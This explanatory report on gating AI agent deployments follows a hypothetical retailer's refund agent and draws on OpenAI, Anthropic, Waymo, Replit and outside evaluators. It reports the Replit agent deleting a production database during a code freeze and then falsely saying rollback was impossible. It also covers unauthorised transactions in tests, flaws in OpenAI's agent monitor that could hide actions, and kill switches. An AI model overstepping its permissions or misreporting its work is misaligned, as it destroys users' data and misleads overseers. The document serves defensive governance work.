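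A test can also be set up incorrectly. In a later AISI exercise, a misconfiguration started Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, further inside a simulated company network than the researchers had intended, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Both models completed the exercise in every uninterrupted run, but those runs don't show whether they could have broken in from outside.

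OpenAI warns that its own result of zero "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary" in real settings. Its system card also reports tests that are closer to the retailer's work. In simulated office software, with deliberately ambiguous instructions, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of tests and Astra in 6.8%. When the models could also read a policy on when to ask for confirmation, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%. The policy lowered Sol's rate much more than Astra's, so a supplier's figure may not hold under the retailer's own instructions.

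Replaying real work is one way to make tests more like actual use. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had the new model continue from there with simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73. Another model was shown pairs of real and simulated records and asked to pick the real one. It picked Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The retailer could replay old customer conversations in the same way, with a simulated payment system.

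### How a safety case combines evidence

None of these results could justify opening stage C by itself. A safety case combines them into an argument. It begins with a claim about a system in a particular setting, divides that claim into narrower ones, and explains why the evidence for each is good enough. The retailer might claim that its agent can safely pay at most 20 refunds a day, of up to €50 each, for one month. Four narrower claims could support this:

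- Refunds can't reach a stranger, because the payment system sends money only to the card or account that paid for the order. Engineers test this by trying to send refunds elsewhere.
- Ordinary mistakes are rare. In a test with 3,000 payments on past requests, at most eight are wrong, which supports a rate below 0.5%.
- An attack costs at most €1,000 a day, because the payment system then stops. Testers try to push it past the limit.
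- Staff can switch the tool off within ten minutes, as a timed drill shows.

The residual risk is a loss of up to €1,000 for each day that an attack goes unnoticed, and somebody has to accept it. Writing the argument down shows that the retailer can go ahead even though red-teaming can't rule out an attack, because the payment limit would cap losses even if the agent obeyed every attacker. It also shows that the argument would fail if a manager raised the limit to €100,000, even though all the test results would still stand.

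Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and AI developers have recently taken up the idea. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that AI alignment researchers have borrowed the name without much of the method. Its main criticism is that they mostly try to show a finished model is safe to release because tests found no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft engineers test their engines, but they base their argument for safety on decisions made throughout design and development. The paper also faults one published example of an AI safety case for attaching evidence directly to a claim without arguing why the evidence supports it.

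In the older practice, engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they can't, they reduce its likelihood or severity, then record the remaining risk. The person who owns that risk decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. Under a British principle, risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner may stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The retailer's rule about where refunds go eliminates a hazard, while the daily limit only makes one less severe.

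The critique is persuasive for companies that train their own models. A retailer that rents a model can't document how its supplier trained it, and can provide design and development evidence only for its own tools and software. The retailer would do better to treat the model as a part that will sometimes fail. Feakins and colleagues sketch their approach for two hazards but don't test whether it leads to better release decisions.

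They also discuss an objection that safety cases distort people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. That answers the objection only if the people writing the safety case also look for unfavourable evidence, and a team hoping to launch has a reason not to look very hard. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, tries to deal with this by assigning the writing of the safety case to people outside the teams that run its safety methods.

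### Waymo's release decisions

Waymo reviews its driving system before safety-relevant software updates, expansion into new areas and the introduction of a new vehicle, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025). Its approval covers the vehicle and the area as well as the software, so a car that has passed in one city needs another review before it drives in a very different one, much as the retailer's agent needs another before it gets a new tool.

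*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria used in the review. One compares predicted collision rates with a benchmark based on human drivers. Others cover cybersecurity, traffic rules, and behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists. Some concern the safety work itself, such as whether engineers have finished every analysis they planned. Waymo sets or reconfirms the target for each criterion before the evaluation starts, and senior staff then consider all the results together. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine such different risks into a single number.

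No criterion automatically outranks the others, and a single failing indicator seldom settles the decision. A single event can still block a release, as Favarò and colleagues say has happened. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a stricter order, in which a vehicle must meet every fixed requirement before its remaining risk is judged.

The stricter order suits the retailer's blockers on disclosure, because high accuracy doesn't make up for reading out a stranger's address. Weighing makes more sense where one goal competes with another. An agent that wrongly refuses 1.1% of valid refunds, slightly over the limit, but wrongly pays only 0.1%, well under it, may be better than one that just meets both limits. The danger is that people who want to launch will always find some strength to offset a missed target. Fixed targets make this harder,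 but Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical ones, so outsiders can't judge how strict Waymo is.

Waymo usually adds new criteria to its review for information only, and some later "graduate" into the formal set. An evaluation used only for tracking can therefore become one that can block a release.

Waymo's approval also sets the size of the release. The company can introduce new software gradually across the fleet, cap the total mileage, allow less mileage in some cities than in others, or exclude conditions such as denser fog. The same evidence can therefore be enough for a small release but too little for a large one. If the retailer's agent passed 300 refund tests without an error, its error rate could still be as high as 1%. Errors at that rate would cost at most €10 a day on average in a pilot of 20 refunds a day, but up to €1,000 a day at 2,000 refunds.

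After a release, Waymo checks whether its cars perform as the review predicted. The retailer can do the same with its pilot, which would pay 140 refunds in the first week. If five of them were wrong, the test probably missed something, because with a true error rate of 1%, the chance of five or more wrong refunds would be less than 2%.

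## Who owns a gate, and who can overrule the owner?

After the retailer's refund tests, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough, and someone has to answer for the losses if they aren't. In many companies one person does both, often the person who wanted the tool. The retailer should separate four roles: supplying the evidence, judging it, keeping the gate closed, and accepting the risk that remains after the safeguards.

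### Four roles at the retailer

| Role | Before the agent reads orders (stage B) | Before it pays refunds (stage C) |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies the evidence | The product lead's team runs the tests, and the owner of each data source audits its permissions | The product lead's team runs the tests, and customer operations provides past staff decisions |
| Judges the evidence | Security | Security judges the attacks, and customer operations judges the refund decisions |
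| Can keep the gate closed | The head of data protection | The payments manager |
| Accepts the residual risk | The chief operating officer | The chief operating officer |

Suppose instead that the product lead holds all four roles for stage C and has promised the refund tool by the first of the month. The test of 3,000 payments finds ten wrong ones, two more than the limit. The lead reviews the ten and decides that two of them, a late return and a vase with a hairline crack, were matters of opinion, which reduces the count to eight and opens the gate.

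With ten errors, the true rate could be as high as 0.57%, above the retailer's limit. Nobody has lied, and the lead may even be right about the vase, but the lead had a reason to re-examine only the ten payments that kept the gate closed, not the 2,990 marked correct. If customer operations judges the disputed cases, the lead can still argue about the vase, but someone without a launch date to meet decides. Ideally that person doesn't know how many errors the limit allows.

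The payments manager then checks that every blocker is met, including those that customer operations did not judge. If the chief operating officer wants to go ahead despite ten errors, the officer should sign a waiver. Without that rule, the officer could keep asking the payments manager to "take another look" until the answer changed, and the record would show the manager's approval.

An executive can reasonably accept a possible loss of €1,000 a day, because it is the retailer's money. But if the agent discloses a home address, the customer suffers the harm, and nobody asked the customer to accept it. So the retailer could let the chief operating officer waive the limit on refund errors but not the zero limits on disclosure.

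A company with three employees can't give each role to a different person, but it should at least make sure that whoever wants the launch isn't the only person who can stop it.

### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which covers severe harms such as help with biological weapons, divides responsibility for these decisions. Staff report on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, assesses those reports. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

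The advisory group can't keep a gate closed, because the framework lets OpenAI's leadership decide without the group's participation and gives the group no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms and may be reappointed. OpenAI says these terms balance continuity with fresh perspectives, but they could also make members reluctant to object to many launches.

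One argument for giving the decision to a single executive is that everyone knows who made it if something goes wrong. Another is that a committee with an unlimited veto could block every launch without having to answer for the delays. But the chief executive, who accepts the risk, is also responsible for the company's commercial success and so has strong reasons to want the launch.

The board of directors can reverse the chief executive's decisions. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports. In a February update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. But the framework doesn't require the committee to approve each launch beforehand. The chief executive's decision stands unless the directors act, so their power is useful only if they hear about a dispute in time.

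OpenAI has published these rules, but outsiders may never learn whether the chief executive followed the advisory group's advice in a particular case. For major deployments, the company promises to publish test results and its reasons for deploying, but the list of what it will publish doesn't include the group's recommendation. Employees can request a summary of the recommendation.

The arrangement may change soon. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates to 2023. Some research was on hold at the time. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, said staff could not continue until their training runs met the new requirements, however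 long that took.

OpenAI (2026) introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document, on 28 May to meet new legal requirements. Under the framework, the company records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might stop holding. The retailer's chief operating officer could do the same by writing: "I accept a loss of up to €1,000 a day while the payment system stops at that amount and refunds go only to the card or account that paid." If an engineer changes either control, the acceptance lapses and the officer has to decide again.

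### Anthropic's policy and its trustees

Anthropic's equivalent is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it rewrote in February 2026 as version 3.0. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the policy creates veto points on big capability advances for the chief executive, a second executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its public mission. If each can block a launch, the chief executive's consent is not enough. But thezvi considers the policy a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

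Anthropic says that version 3.2, dated 29 April 2026, now lets the Trust request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models, and approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the reviewers must know AI safety research well, have incentives to be honest about Anthropic's safety and be free of major conflicts of interest. The Trust, which is separate from management, therefore has some say over who judges the evidence, whereas OpenAI's leadership appoints its own advisory group.

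Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also includes a review, written by Claude, of one of its risk assessments. Claude may spot errors that people missed, but it has a weakness as a judge of whether Anthropic's models are misaligned, because it is one of them.

A competitor can also affect whether Anthropic's gate stays closed. Under version 3.0, the company would not stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, The Indian Express reports. The argument is that holding back would then do little to reduce the world's total risk. OpenAI's framework allows a similar adjustment. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that another developer has released such a system without comparable safeguards. It may then relax its own safeguards only if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must disclose the change publicly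 and stay more protective than the other developer. The argument about total risk would not help the retailer much, because a rival's careless refund agent doesn't reduce the retailer's own losses.

In late November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks. The company did not wait for a failed test, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no specific incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

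Anthropic will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January, so the company that imposed the delay will also decide when to end it. Amodei wants some of that judgement to move outside the company, and in the same essay he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license.

### When an approver doesn't answer

A gate owner may also be unavailable when a decision is due. AWS warns that if a change waits several days for an absent approver, people may drop it or bypass approval. AWS suggests approving low-risk changes automatically once the deadline passes and sending higher-risk ones to a backup approver.

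In AWS's own scheme, automatic approval should rarely matter, since low-risk changes need only automated tests and don't wait for a human approver. It becomes important if an organisation adds a human approver for these changes, and the danger is then that someone puts a change in the wrong tier. Suppose someone deleted "and sends a photo" from the refund instructions and classified the change as a minor wording edit. If nobody reviewed it within two days, the new instructions would go live.

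If the owner of a safety gate doesn't answer a request, the request should be treated as refused. The agent's access then stays as it is, and the retailer loses only the benefit of the change. Suppose the payments manager is away for three days when the product team asks to stop having staff confirm refunds. Confirmation costs about €670 a day in staff time, so waiting costs about €2,000. If a fault could lose €100,000 before anyone noticed, approving the request automatically would save money on average only if the chance that the manager would have caught such a fault were below 2%.

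Waiting can also cause harm. If a change repairs a database filter that is leaking addresses, delaying it leaves more customers exposed. Staff should therefore be able to narrow the agent's access immediately and explain afterwards, and need approval only to widen it. OpenAI's framework has a related provision that lets the company ask the Safety Advisory Group to process a report urgently when a risk of severe harm develops quickly.

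The retailer should name the backup approver in advance and choose someone with no stake in the launch. If an unanswered request goes to the product lead, the lead can open the gate by waiting. A team might also learn to submit its riskiest changes when the stricter approver is away. The retailer could detect this by logging who approved each change and which approver they were covering for.

### External change boards

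Some companies require a board outside the development team to approve every software change. The best-known evidence against this comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), which studies how organisations build and release software. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported that teams needing approval from an external body delivered software more slowly, and that their changes failed no less often. DORA's 2019 report again linked external approval to slower delivery and found no evidence that it reduced failures. The researchers recommend review by colleagues during development, supported by automated tests.

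The evidence comes from surveys in which people who work with software described their own organisations. The researchers looked for statistical relationships between the answers, and these can't show that the boards caused the delays. An organisation may set up a board because it has a history of failures, and this could hide any benefit the board brings.

A more important limitation for agents is that DORA measured how often changes caused ordinary trouble, such as an outage that needed a quick fix, and did not study rare, severe harm. Suppose 10% of changes cause a problem and one in 10,000 exposes customers' records. A board that prevented half of those exposures would reduce the overall failure rate from 10% to 9.995%, a difference far too small for a survey to detect. This example doesn't show that boards prevent severe harm, and a board that spends an afternoon reading summaries of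 40 changes probably doesn't prevent much.

Slow approval may add risk. A team that can release only once a month will put more changes into each release, which makes it harder to find the one that caused a fault. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined several changes in this way.

The DORA results are a good reason not to send minor changes, such as typo fixes, to the payments manager. They are much weaker evidence against having one named owner decide, using conditions written beforehand, whether an agent may start paying out money. The retailer can use peer review for the courier's tracking service and leave the few high-tier changes to the owner.

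### Outside evaluators at the AI laboratories

A change board is outside the team but inside the company. Since the summer of 2026, AI laboratories have also let people from other organisations examine their safety work from within. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff.

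External evaluators found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

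In September Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. OpenAI's November agreements with four outside organisations were its first step towards keeping that promise. The table draws on the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

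| Organisation | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, who may interview staff selected by OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
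| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |

Many safety researchers objected that this falls well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the research team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

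OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The Straits Times reports that AI companies also worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. That concern can justify some limits on publication, but it is a weaker reason for companies to choose which employees an assessor may question.

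Apollo's terms improve on those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

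Access is of limited use without enough time. After the attack on Hugging Face, three outside researchers investigated OpenAI and had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

In a separate, longer review of Anthropic, METR analysed internal data and interviewed employees for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared the public and private versions of the August Risk Report and said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration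 that was occurring". METR's criticism was of the public version, so Anthropic's decision-makers may have had a more accurate picture than the public did.

METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, many of which matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also acknowledged that Anthropic's heavy redactions make METR's work harder to check. He described the review as separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised.

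These reviews are fairly good evidence that outsiders find things a company has missed or left out of its public account. They don't show how much the company's own staff would have found with the same time and freedom. They also don't test outside approval, because under the published terms none of these organisations can keep a gate closed. In thezvi's view, none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. The closest plan to such a check is a second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, which would include information on how test results influence release decisions.

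The retailer has a smaller version of the same problem when it hires two outside testers for stage C. If the product lead chooses what they may attack and receives their report first, the payments manager may see only the reassuring parts. The contract should let the testers choose their own attacks and require them to send the full report to the payments manager and the product lead on the same day, including a list of anything they asked to see but couldn't.

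## How is a closed gate enforced in software?

Suppose the payments manager reads the outside testers' report and refuses to open stage C. The retailer could leave the refund tool connected and add "Do not issue refunds" to the agent's instructions, or it could disconnect the tool. The instruction fails whenever the model misapplies it, stops following it in a long conversation or issues a refund because a customer keeps asking. Disconnecting the tool prevents the agent from issuing refunds, although the model might still send a customer a false message that one is on its way.

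Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, argues that "the model is not a security boundary", so every control should hold even if an attacker has full control of the agent. By that standard, the instruction provides no protection, although explicit warnings did help in the tests by Jia and colleagues. The retailer should keep the instruction, partly because it discourages the agent from promising refunds, but shouldn't count it as the gate.

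If engineers disconnect the refund tool only by removing it from the list the model sees, the agent's account may still have permission to make payments, and any later tool that uses that account would have the same permission. The payment system itself has to refuse the agent's requests.

### Replit's code freeze

Replit's AI agent builds software for its users. On 18 July 2025 one user, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, wrote on X that Replit "goes rogue during a code freeze and shutdown and deletes our entire database" (reproduced in SFist, 2025). Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, but the agent could still write to the database.

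Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July that an agent working in a development environment, where developers normally build and test software, had deleted data from the production database, which holds the live data. He called this "unacceptable". The agent evidently had access to both environments. According to Masad's post, quoted by The Stack, Replit had started to separate the development and production databases automatically "to prevent this categorically". It was also working on staging environments, rehearsal copies of the live system.

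Fortune (2025) reports that Replit also improved its rollback systems and was developing a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. That mode comes closest to what Lemkin wanted from the freeze. Tom's Hardware reports that Masad also acknowledged the complaints about the code freeze.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he later posted that the rollback had worked, as LatestLY shows. An operator should therefore check backups and permissions in the systems that hold them, because the agent's account may be wrong.

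Separate databases prevent this kind of loss whatever the agent misunderstands, because a mistaken deletion in development destroys only test data. They help less with an agent whose job is to change live data. The retailer's agent needs access to the real payment system to pay a refund, so the retailer needs controls on what the agent can do there.

### Five places to put the gate

The retailer can enforce its gate in the agent's prompt, the build pipeline, a feature flag, the agent's credentials or a gateway. The build pipeline is the series of automatic steps that turns engineers' changes into a running version. A feature flag switches a function on or off without a new release. Credentials are the keys or tokens that identify the agent to other systems. A gateway is a server that checks the agent's tool calls before they reach the tools.

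| Place | What it stops | What it misses | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Refunds the model would have paid if nobody had told it not to | Any case in which the model doesn't comply | Anyone who can edit the instructions |
| Build pipeline | The release of a version that contains an unapproved tool | Changes to settings or permissions after release | The pipeline's administrators |
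| Feature flag | Use of the tool while the flag is off | Other tools that use the same payment account | Anyone with access to the flag, often the product team |
| Credentials | Every request the payment system doesn't recognise as authorised | Bad refunds within the agent's permissions | Whoever issues the credentials |
| Gateway | Calls to unapproved tools, or with forbidden amounts | Calls that reach a tool by another route | Whoever can edit the gateway's rules |

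The last column often matters most, because if the product lead can edit the gateway's rules, the payments manager's refusal holds only if the lead cooperates, however good the gateway is. A feature flag has this weakness in most companies, but it is also the fastest way to withdraw a tool. The retailer could let anyone on the team turn the refund flag off but allow only the payments manager to turn it on.

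Credentials are hard to bypass because the payment system checks them outside the agent's software. But they are often coarse. A token may let the agent issue refunds without limiting them to €50, so it would also permit a refund of €5,000. A gateway can check the details of each call, which Podala Narasimha considers essential because the harm often depends on them. For example, an agent that manages servers may need to change how many copies of a program are running, but setting the number to zero shuts the program down.

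Podala Narasimha puts the most important rules in two places, so that one misconfiguration isn't enough to cause harm. The retailer could enforce the €50 cap in both the gateway and the payment system. It would then have to test that the two caps match, since somebody may raise one and forget the other.

### Anthropic's approval hooks

Anthropic describes a smaller version of this check in its guidance for companies that use its programming agent, Claude Code. A hook is a script that runs just before the agent acts and can allow the action, ask a person or block it. Anthropic's example is an insurer whose agent can release new versions of a customer portal:

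- In development, the hook allows every release.
- In staging, it asks the person running the session to confirm, unless the release comes from the company's main pipeline.
- In production, it looks up a change ticket and allows the release only if the ticket is approved for that exact version.

The hook blocks any release it has no rule for, and Claude Code also blocks the release if the script can't start or takes too long. When the hook blocks a production release, it returns instructions for getting approval, so the agent can pass them on.

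Asking the person who runs the session works when that person is entitled to decide. At the retailer, though, that person would be an engineer on the product team, confirming the team's own request. The recorded approval solves this because the hook checks for the release manager's decision, which nobody in the session can supply. If a session runs unattended, Claude Code treats an unanswered question as a refusal.

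Where the hook is stored determines who can disable it. Engineers can switch off a hook stored in a project's own settings. Companies can instead put it in managed settings, which an administrator controls and an engineer's own settings can't override. The script that the hook runs must also be in a folder that only administrators can change. Otherwise an engineer could leave the hook in place and edit the script to approve everything.

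Managed hooks still have limits, which Anthropic documents. The script runs on the engineer's computer, and an engineer who changes its environment can change its result. Anthropic therefore recommends that the production server check the ticket too. An administrator can also disable the hook by accident. Companies can deliver managed settings through Anthropic's admin console or install them on each device. By default, if the console sets even one policy, Claude Code ignores most of the device's copy without warning. A review of the settings file might miss this, but attempting an unapproved release would reveal it.

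Refusals are worth recording as well as approvals. Podala Narasimha considers a sudden rise in refused calls a strong sign of attempted prompt injection. Claude Code versions released before mid-November 2026 do not record when a managed hook refuses a direct tool call, so a company using them could miss that sign.

### Permissions by environment

Podala Narasimha's paper is about agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers. It sorts the agents' tools by what the tools can do and sets a different rule for each environment.

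| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the proposal before it takes effect |
| Make a change | Automatic | Notify staff | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Denied |

Under these rules, Replit's agent would have needed approval to delete a development database and could not have deleted a production one. Nobody can approve a production deletion on the spot, so a tired engineer can't allow one by clicking "yes". Approvals for other changes expire and apply to one exact call, so an agent couldn't use approval for a €20 refund to pay €50.

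The top row, which makes reading automatic everywhere, would not suit the retailer. In the paper, the agents mostly read technical logs and are separately limited to particular parts of the system. For a support agent, stage B consists entirely of reading customers' orders, and it has its own gate. The retailer could allow automatic reading in development only if the database there contains invented customers.

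The table is a sensible starting point, but nobody has shown how well it works. Podala Narasimha, an independent researcher, describes how the design would handle four hypothetical failures but reports no measured attack rates or costs. Narasimha also acknowledges that software rules can't determine whether a permitted action is wise.

### The refund tool from request to expiry

Suppose engineers repair what the outside testers found, and the product team asks for stage C again. It starts by declaring what the agent will be able to do:

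```yaml
agent: support-agent
version: a81d03c           # exact model, instructions, tool code and database filter
tools:
  get_my_orders: read
  issue_refund:
    max_per_refund: 50 EUR
    max_per_day: 20
    pay_to: original payment method
share_of_conversations: 1%
approval_record: GATE-147  # stored where the product team cannot edit it
approval_lasts: 30 days
credential_lasts: 15 minutes
if_a_check_fails: refuse refunds
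```

The pipeline compares this file with the last approved one and finds that `issue_refund` is new. That puts the change in the high-risk tier, even if the engineer described it as a small update. The comparison can't detect a tool that nobody declared, so the gateway blocks calls to any tool that isn't on the approved list. An engineer who forgets to declare a tool will soon notice that it doesn't work.

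The pipeline should also compare the tools' descriptions, because the model reads them when it decides which tool to use. A supplier such as the courier could change its tool's description months after approval. Podala Narasimha's gateway stores a hash of the description (a short fingerprint calculated from the text) and suspends the tool if the hash changes.

Next, the pipeline runs the stage C tests on version a81d03c with a simulated payment system. If an automated test fails, the request stops. Otherwise, customer operations settles the disputed refund decisions, and the results go to the payments manager, who signs record GATE-147. The record repeats the version and the limits, so nobody can raise the cap in the file and keep the old approval. Neither the product team nor the agent can edit the record. Anthropic's hook likewise depends on the agent being unable to edit change tickets,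 because otherwise it could approve its own release.

The payment system accepts refunds only with a token from a separate credential service. Before issuing one, the service checks that GATE-147 is signed, in date and valid for the version now running. It gets the version from the platform that runs the agent, not from the agent. The token should also name the logged-in customer, so that the agent can refund only that customer's orders.

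If someone edits the instructions the next day, even to correct a typo, the version changes and the service stops issuing refund tokens. The retailer could let the pipeline transfer the approval to the new version after a low-risk edit, once the tests pass.

Each token lasts 15 minutes, so the agent could keep issuing refunds for up to 15 minutes after the manager withdrew approval. At 2,000 refunds a day, that would be about 21 refunds and at most €1,050. Shorter-lived tokens would reduce the possible loss, but even a brief fault in the credential service would then interrupt refunds.

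At first, the harness offers the refund tool in only 1% of conversations. The approval expires after 30 days. The credential service then stops issuing tokens, and the agent automatically returns to stage B. The retailer should choose an expiry date when enough staff are at work to take over the refunds.

Before the pilot starts, engineers can test the gate by requesting a refund with an expired record, with the wrong version, and with the credential service switched off. None of these requests should produce a payment.

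### Stopping an agent that is already running

Withdrawing credentials takes away an agent's tools, but the model can keep running. On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced a system that cuts off the model's output instead. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system as a central way to track and stop model workloads across the company's research infrastructure.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room can stop a research job. Control Room gives each job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation, an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and rejects the request if a monitoring system has ordered the job to stop. OpenAI also requires every research job that uses agents to have an approved safety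 case.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers write the code for individual jobs in many different ways and often change it, so a stop command there might not work when needed. All the jobs get their output through a much smaller and more uniform set of engines. For the same reason, the retailer's daily limit belongs in the payment system, which every refund has to pass through.

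OpenAI states that Control Room halts output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The delay occurs because the system briefly stores recent authorisations to handle the volume of requests, and OpenAI hopes to reduce it to zero. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent performance results and hasn't said how often it has used the system or how many of the stops were false alarms.

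The 35 seconds also exclude the time staff take to decide whether to stop a run. During the network incident of September 2026, OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. The run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it manually two and a half hours later. If staff had decided to stop the run as soon as the review began, a system like Control Room could have ended it less than 20 minutes after the behaviour started.

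OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive. The retailer could set a shorter limit for refunds, since switching off the tool for an hour costs much less than interrupting a large training run.

If Control Room breaks down or someone shuts it off or tampers with it, the engines reject all the requests it covers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports that this protection applies to all research jobs on frontier models and that OpenAI is extending it to other research. The same policy would be workable for the retailer. If its credential service failed for an hour at full volume, about 83 refund requests would go to staff, who would need roughly seven hours to handle them.

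A stopped job can't get more output from a model, but CIOL notes that the rest of its process may keep running. At the retailer, a refund that the agent had already submitted would still go out unless staff cancelled it during the holding period.

Control Room covers OpenAI's own research. The company has separate systems for taking down models that customers use, but a retailer that rents a model needs its own way to stop a single agent. Podala Narasimha recommends one rehearsed action that revokes the agent's identity, shuts down its process, isolates it from the network and ends its sessions at the gateway.

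The rate of refunds needs a limit even if the agent can be stopped quickly. If an attack triggered ten refunds a second at full volume, the agent could pay 350 of them, worth up to €17,500, in 35 seconds. Ordinary demand averages fewer than two refunds a minute. If the payment system allowed five in each clock minute, the agent could pay at most ten in those 35 seconds, worth up to €500, because the period could span two clock minutes.

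## How is a blocker lifted, and what closes the gate again?

The credential service blocks the retailer's agent from paying refunds until the payments manager signs the approval record, so the manager needs to know what counts as a good reason to sign. A blocker can be lifted in four ways, and the agent meets the original condition in only one of them.

### Four ways a blocker goes away

Suppose again that the agent makes ten wrong payments in a test of 3,000, when the limit allows eight. The retailer has four options:

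- **Meet the condition.** Engineers find that the agent misreads return dates, repair the fault and pass a new test on new cases.
- **Narrow the release.** Eight of the ten errors involved damage claims. The agent pays only for parcels that the warehouse has scanned as returned, and staff keep the damage claims.
- **Accept the risk.** The chief operating officer signs a waiver, and the agent starts work with the fault unrepaired.
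- **Rewrite the condition.** The retailer raises the permitted error rate from 0.5% to 0.6%, and the same ten errors now pass.

A product team could describe any of these as "blocker resolved", so the record has to make clear which one happened.

| Way | What the record needs | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Condition met | The result, the exact version tested, any earlier failed attempts, and who judged disputed cases | Nothing, until the version changes or the result expires |
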